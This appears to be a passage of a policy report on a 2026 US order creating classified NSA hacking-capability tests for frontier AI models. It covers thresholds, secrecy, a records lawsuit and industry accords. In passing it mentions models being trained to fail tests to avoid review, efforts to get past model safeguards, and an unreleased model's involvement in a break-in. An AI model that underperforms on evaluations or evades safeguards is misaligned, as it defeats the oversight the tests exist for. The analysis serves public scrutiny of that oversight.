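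The dispute over Fable 5 was about whether people could get past the model's safeguards, so a capability test would not have settled it. Fable 5 is the general-release version of Mythos 5, so the two should score similarly in a test with the safeguards off. The order's benchmarking process covers cyber capabilities and does not mention safeguards. Officials could use it to identify which models need strong safeguards, but not to check whether those safeguards work.

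A threshold also requires a test that distinguishes the models above it from those below it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview tied on Cybench, so in April that test could not have supported a threshold between them, but ExploitGym could have a month later. A saturated test can still be used for a low threshold.

How long a test remains useful therefore depends on the kind of threshold the government chooses. If it chose a fixed level of skill, such as completing AISI's range The Last Ones, the test would never need to get harder, but the list of covered models would keep growing. In April only one model had completed that range, and by July even the open-weight Kimi K3 had done it once. Reviewing every model above such a level would soon be a lot of work.

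The alternative is a threshold that rises with the frontier and covers only the strongest current models. This would keep the number of reviews manageable, but the agencies would need harder tests for each generation of models, and AISI's hardest range lasted only one generation. The order does not specify which kind of threshold to use, though its instruction to "maintain" the process allows for revisions.

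Even a test of the right difficulty gives uncertain results for models near the threshold. Suppose the government sets the threshold at a success rate of 50%, and a model's true rate is 45%. On a test with 40 tasks, the model would reach 50% by luck about one time in three. With 400 tasks, this would happen about one time in 40.

Officials who worry more about missing a dangerous model could cover every model that is not clearly below the threshold. By the usual 95% standard, they would cover any model scoring above roughly 35% on the 40-task test, or 45% on the larger one. A smaller test is cheaper to build but would put more models under review.

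A threshold score also means little unless the government specifies how to run the test. In the Lyptus study, a larger token budget more than tripled one model's time horizon, and a change that large could move a model across a threshold. In discussing GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that no benchmark threshold covers all the uses people may find for a model, alone or with other tools.

Developers can ask for a designation while a model is still in development, but the 30-day access period is counted back from the planned release date. A model that a company uses only internally has no such date. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, wants disclosure to cover any sufficiently capable system at any stage of development. The Hugging Face break-in supports this proposal because it involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

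### Arguments about a classified test

Classifying test tasks keeps them out of the public material on which developers train their models. That would remove the doubt that arises with Cybench, whose solutions are online, about whether models have already seen the answers. But if the government ran its tests on a developer's servers, it would have to strictly limit what the company could record to keep the tasks secret. The alternative would be for officials to run the model on their own machines. Even if the tasks stayed secret, models could still master them by becoming more skilled.

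A classified test could also use material that nobody can responsibly publish, such as the unpublished flaws that the evaluation company EquiStamp would have had to buy for its harder benchmark. The NSA could test models on any such flaws it already knows of, but it would have to leave them unfixed for as long as it used them. That would conflict with section 2 of the order, which directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to find and repair vulnerabilities.

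A columnist at the news outlet Semafor defends the secrecy, arguing that the practical purpose of the guidelines is to give the US government a head start in learning what new models can do, which could help both its cyber operations and its defences. A government would want to keep that knowledge private anyway. This is a good reason to hide the tasks and detailed results, but a weaker one for hiding the general criteria, since developers have to know roughly which models to submit.

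Critics worry mainly about how much discretion secrecy gives officials. Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria as it usually can on federal standards. Foreign developers may also hesitate to hand a model to an American intelligence agency. Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, notes that the government could widen or narrow its reviews without public notice.

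The threshold could also affect competition. A designation gives the government a role in choosing early users, and the order has no criteria for selecting them, as A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* observes. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that an opaque NSA benchmark would let officials favor some companies over others. They supported the order anyway because they thought the alternative was government access through back channels, with no stable rules. The treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI in June fits their description of that alternative fairly well, although it happened after Trump had signed the order.

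An article in Tech Policy Press, an outlet on technology and democracy, objects that the order provides no outside oversight. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. The article adds that nobody could use freedom of information requests to obtain the criteria or the results.

Epoch AI could find faults in CyberGym because its tasks were public. Similar faults in a classified test could lead to a wrong designation that few people could question. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials decide who can look for such errors.

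Unclassified government results could serve as a partial check, but their publication was also in doubt. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cited reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. However, CAISI published its evaluation of Kimi K3 in July.

A later article in Tech Policy Press proposes a compromise in which the detailed tests stay classified, but developers can use a public screen to find out whether the government will review their model. The screen could use computing power or measured capability, and officials would update it over time. It would only have to catch nearly every model that might be covered, not rank the best ones. The classified tests could then clear any models flagged unnecessarily.

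Computing power is the easier of the two to measure, but it may be a poor guide to hacking skill. MopMonk, a security model built on the inexpensive DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, solved more ExploitGym tasks than Mythos Preview had in May, although probably under different conditions. A public capability test with a low threshold might catch such a model, and it would still work as a screen after the strongest models had saturated it. But a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, so officials would still need the power to test models that scored below it.

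## What became of the US testing framework

On 3 August 2026 a White House official announced that the administration had finished its framework for reviewing new AI models by the 1 August deadline. The administration has not published the framework, and what the public knows about it comes mostly from reporters' unnamed sources and a lawsuit over government records. The scores from the classified hacking tests and the threshold for a "covered" model remain secret.

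### Completion and briefing in August

The order had told the agencies to create a classified benchmarking process with a threshold and a voluntary framework for working with developers. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes the official only on the framework, which the official called "complete by the deadline". The Reuters report *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) presents the announcement as being about the tests themselves. The official did not tell Reuters what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. The evidence that the tests were ready on time is therefore one unnamed official's statement, which the two outlets report slightly differently.

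Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. The official told Axios that the administration was also talking to "many more" companies, but would not describe the contents. The official said the contents were unclassified, but that did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone".

White House staff briefed the industry on 4 August. According to Forlini, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room for the discussion of the framework itself. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported the same day that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, so companies that were not invited could not find out what it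 contained. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that officials still told the firms they would hold a public event later in August to promote it.

### Reported contents

The fullest account, Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), reports that the framework covers a frontier model only if it is closed (its developer keeps the parameters private), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. People briefed on the framework say it does not clearly define either of the last two conditions.

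The framework's term "state-of-the-art" suggests a threshold that rises as frontier models improve. But the NSA's classified threshold may be more exact than that wording, and could still be a fixed score.

Officials from several parts of the administration review the model for up to 30 days. During that time, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it.

The framework also limits employees' access to the model during the review. Nolan takes these to be the developer's own staff, and notes that earlier proposals have overlooked companies' internal use of unreleased models. Even on that reading, the limit would apply only during the review, so a developer could use the model internally for months beforehand.

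Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible, which makes it more likely that the government tests the model customers will get. Earlier versions can be less capable. AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, and only the later one completed Cooling Tower. But officials then see the model late, when the developer has a launch date and little time to fix any problems they find.

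### Open-weight models

The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them once developers have released them. On the day of the briefing, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the Black Hat security conference that the administration wanted the rest of the world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). But officials told companies that they were considering adding open models to the framework, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) in the conservative outlet The Daily Signal.

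A review before release would arguably matter more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. AISI estimated in July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, so officials who test closed models well will usually see a given level of hacking skill before an open model reaches it. That would give them some warning, but no chance to ask the open model's developer for changes before its release.

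Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and a voluntary American programme has little influence over their developers. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. The government has other options, and officials had considered trade restrictions on Chinese developers and an advisory discouraging the use of their models.

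People disagree about whom the exclusion helps. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that it could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". American companies with open models also avoid a review, which may help them catch up with the leaders. But some of them told Nolan that they might lose customers to closed models that seem to have government approval. That would require customers to know which models the government has reviewed, which it has not yet disclosed.

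### The NSA's interest in the models

The NSA, which designates covered models, also wants to use them. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference on 27 August, "We want access to all the models." Kosiba described many conversations with frontier developers but did not name the developers, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

"Access" could mean that the NSA uses a model through the company's service, runs a copy on government computers, or tests it before release. Defense One therefore cautions that Kosiba's remarks do not show that the review programme was fully running or that any company had submitted a model.

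The NSA was already experimenting with versions of Mythos, according to a New York Times report that Defense One cites. Current and former officials said the agency was testing the defences of US military networks and assessing how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. This experience should help the NSA design realistic tests. It also gives the agency its own reason to want early access to the strongest models, apart from judging whether they are safe to release.

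### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The defendants are the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the part of the Commerce Department that restricted Anthropic's models in June.

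Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the terms on which companies take part, the names of the participants, and the criteria for giving "trusted partners" early access. It also asks for the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the government launched in July under the same order, and the legal basis for both programmes. It does not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The group argued that the records would be useless by the time they arrived if the case moved at the usual pace, because developers release new models every few weeks or months. It asked the court to order the agencies to hand over the records by 30 September.

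The White House science office had released the first records, 132 pages, by the middle of September. The AI critic Gary Marcus published samples and found nearly everything of interest blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The pages showed that Michael Kratsios, who heads the science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. They did not show which models the framework covers, how the tests work or what score counts.

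In a court filing of 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records. On 30 October the cyber director's office, replying for all four defendants, said it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

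The government had to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but the article links to the government's letter.

| Withheld records | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
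| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The framework's date supports the official's claim that the administration met the deadline. Its length suggests that it contains little technical detail about the tests, though such detail could be in separate classified documents.

The 28 messages are the best public evidence that the government was running a review programme. According to the list, they concern partners cleared to use "a covered model" before its release. The earliest were sent before the framework existed, when the government was controlling access to Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 case by case. One is a Commerce Department letter, probably the one that let selected partners use Mythos 5 in June. The latest is from 17 September, so officials were still clearing partners at least six weeks after completing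 the framework. The list names no models, and the messages do not show whether a designation was based on a test score.

The government also said that the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists sent to the cyber director's office. Developers therefore seem to propose their own customers, and officials decide which qualify. An organisation that isn't already a customer may have little chance of early access, however useful the model would be for its defences.

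Some of the grounds for withholding the framework look stronger than others. Exemption 1 protects properly classified national security information, and the letter claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage". But in August the White House official had referred to the framework as unclassified. Unless the government has since classified at least part of it, a court may reject the claim. Exemption 5, which protects material such as internal deliberations and legal advice, fits a draft order better than a finished policy. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had filed a separate request for the framework and told Mitchell that final decisions of this kind are "textbook public records".

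Keeping the partner list secret is easier to justify. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and customer lists are a standard example. Attackers could also use a public list to identify organisations with access to a powerful hacking model. Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, here a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds in the documents it reviewed in early November.

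The draft order, dated three days after Trump cancelled the first signing ceremony, is the only record the government identified on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The government also withheld that record, so the lawsuit has so far produced no explanation of which law authorises the review programme.

### Can outsiders check secret voluntary rules?

People on both the left and the right criticized the secrecy. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, called the decision disappointing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, told Mitchell, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

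The programme is hard to check because its rules are both secret and voluntary. Outsiders could see which developers had declined to follow voluntary rules if those rules were public, and a developer penalised for breaking secret but binding rules could at least challenge the penalty in court. The public now cannot tell whether a developer submitted its model, whether the NSA found it dangerous, or whether the developer changed anything as a result.

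Protect Democracy adds that secrecy makes other people's safety work harder. Outside evaluators cannot find out whether the government tests for the kind of behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, so they may repeat its work or leave the same gap. The complaint points out that OpenAI and METR both published detailed accounts of that incident on 26 August, about six weeks after it happened. Those accounts describe how the models behaved and what went wrong. The government could presumably release similar information about its own tests without publishing the tasks.

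The administration did not answer these criticisms in detail. According to Mitchell, defenders of the secrecy cited national security and ongoing changes to the framework. The order supports part of their case, since it classifies the benchmarking process and does not require anyone to publish the framework. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to pass them, or to fail them to avoid a review.

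These are good reasons to hide the tasks, and probably the exact threshold, but much weaker reasons to hide a seven-page description of the procedure that officials have already shown to several competing companies. Officials could publish a dated version even if the document is still changing, as developers do with their own safety frameworks.

Critics also think the arrangement favours large firms. The three leading developers commented on the draft, while companies that weren't invited to the briefing could not plan for rules they had not seen. Some in the industry told Semafor that these companies might stay out of the programme because they knew too little about it. The harm may be limited for now, since Axios reports that many companies with less advanced systems are likely to fall outside the framework. Missing the briefing would matter more to a small developer whose next model was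 close to the frontier.

### Voluntary review or licensing?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described the programme to Semafor as a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The order rules out mandatory licensing, so this argument is about how much choice developers have in practice.

Thierer's side can point to what happened to Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department gave the company ninety minutes to comply with the directive on its two strongest models, according to Protect Democracy. The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax some limits on military use, but a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of that action. A developer deciding whether to take part in the framework would have both measures in mind, even though neither was a penalty for refusing a review under it. A source told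 Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, argues that one step is compulsory even on paper. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), he writes that a company can decline to hand over its model but cannot stop the NSA from labelling it, and cannot see or contest the benchmark behind the label. This is a fair reading of the order, but the NSA would usually need the developer's help to test a model before its release. After release, it could test the public version, but safeguards might hide much of the model's ability. A company that refuses to cooperate can therefore make it difficult for the NSA to label its model early, at least if the model is closed.

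The framework still differs from a licence, because a company that declines a review breaks no rule and the government would have to use some other law to stop the release. The Commerce Department showed in June that it was willing to do this. If a developer declined a review and then released a frontier model without consequences, Thierer's description would be much less convincing.

### Proposals to publish the criteria

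Chilson, who wants the procedure published, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark. Protect Democracy takes nearly the same position in its lawsuit. The two sides therefore disagree less about test security than it seems from the public argument. The remaining dispute is over the procedure, the criteria for trusted partners and the participants' names.

If the government published the procedure, developers would know when to submit a model, who would review it and how to object to a decision. Outsiders could check whether officials had applied the same rules to competing companies. Neither group would know the threshold, but the public screening test proposed in Tech Policy Press would at least show developers whether their model was likely to need a review.

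The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Trahan co-sponsored, goes further and would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led framework. Trahan told Nolan that oversight belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency could publish more than the NSA, but it would probably still need the NSA's help with the most sensitive hacking tests. Civilian control does not guarantee openness, since the reported publication ban that Senator Budd's office raised in June applied to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department.

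### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump signed a separate voluntary accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord originally had no deadlines, and companies face no penalties for missing the ones added since, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

A White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the work. It adopted its charter in mid-October, Gold (2026) reported for Semafor in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The task force began with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

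On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By 31 December each company must form an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also mentions board reviews in January.

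None of these deadlines concerns the classified hacking tests. But an auditor who works with a company all year could examine how it uses a model internally long before a 30-day review begins, which the June framework largely misses. That would require good access and some independence, but the companies choose and presumably pay their auditors. Lawrence Chan's warning that evaluators have to stay on the developers' "good side" would apply to auditors too.

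Four weeks is also a short time to hire an auditor who can judge the hacking ability of frontier models. A company might hire a testing firm it already works with, which could start quickly but would be less independent. The deadline only requires companies to hire an auditor by the end of the year, so a company could meet it before anyone has audited its models.

### Whether the classified tests still separate models

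No public information shows whether the classified tests can still distinguish between the strongest models. The government has released no scores, and it has not disclosed how many models it has tested or whether it has replaced any tasks since August.

The first version may not have lasted. The agencies had 60 days to develop their process, when Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest known hacking models. GPT-6 Astra followed in September and saturated AISI's Zero Energy range, on which Sol had failed every run. A classified test of similar difficulty would have been saturated just as quickly.

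The agencies may have built harder tests. Astra broke through only 10 of the 22 pieces of software in OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, so some tests can still measure progress, and the NSA could use targets that no private evaluator can. Saturation would matter most if "state-of-the-art" covers only the strongest models, because a test that every new model passes can't be used to identify them.

The government could settle the question without revealing any tasks, for example by publishing how many models had scored near the maximum. Protect Democracy's lawsuit will probably not produce that information, because its request leaves out the classified benchmarks and thresholds. Even if the group wins everything it has asked for, the public will learn how the review works but still won't know whether the test it relies on is effective.
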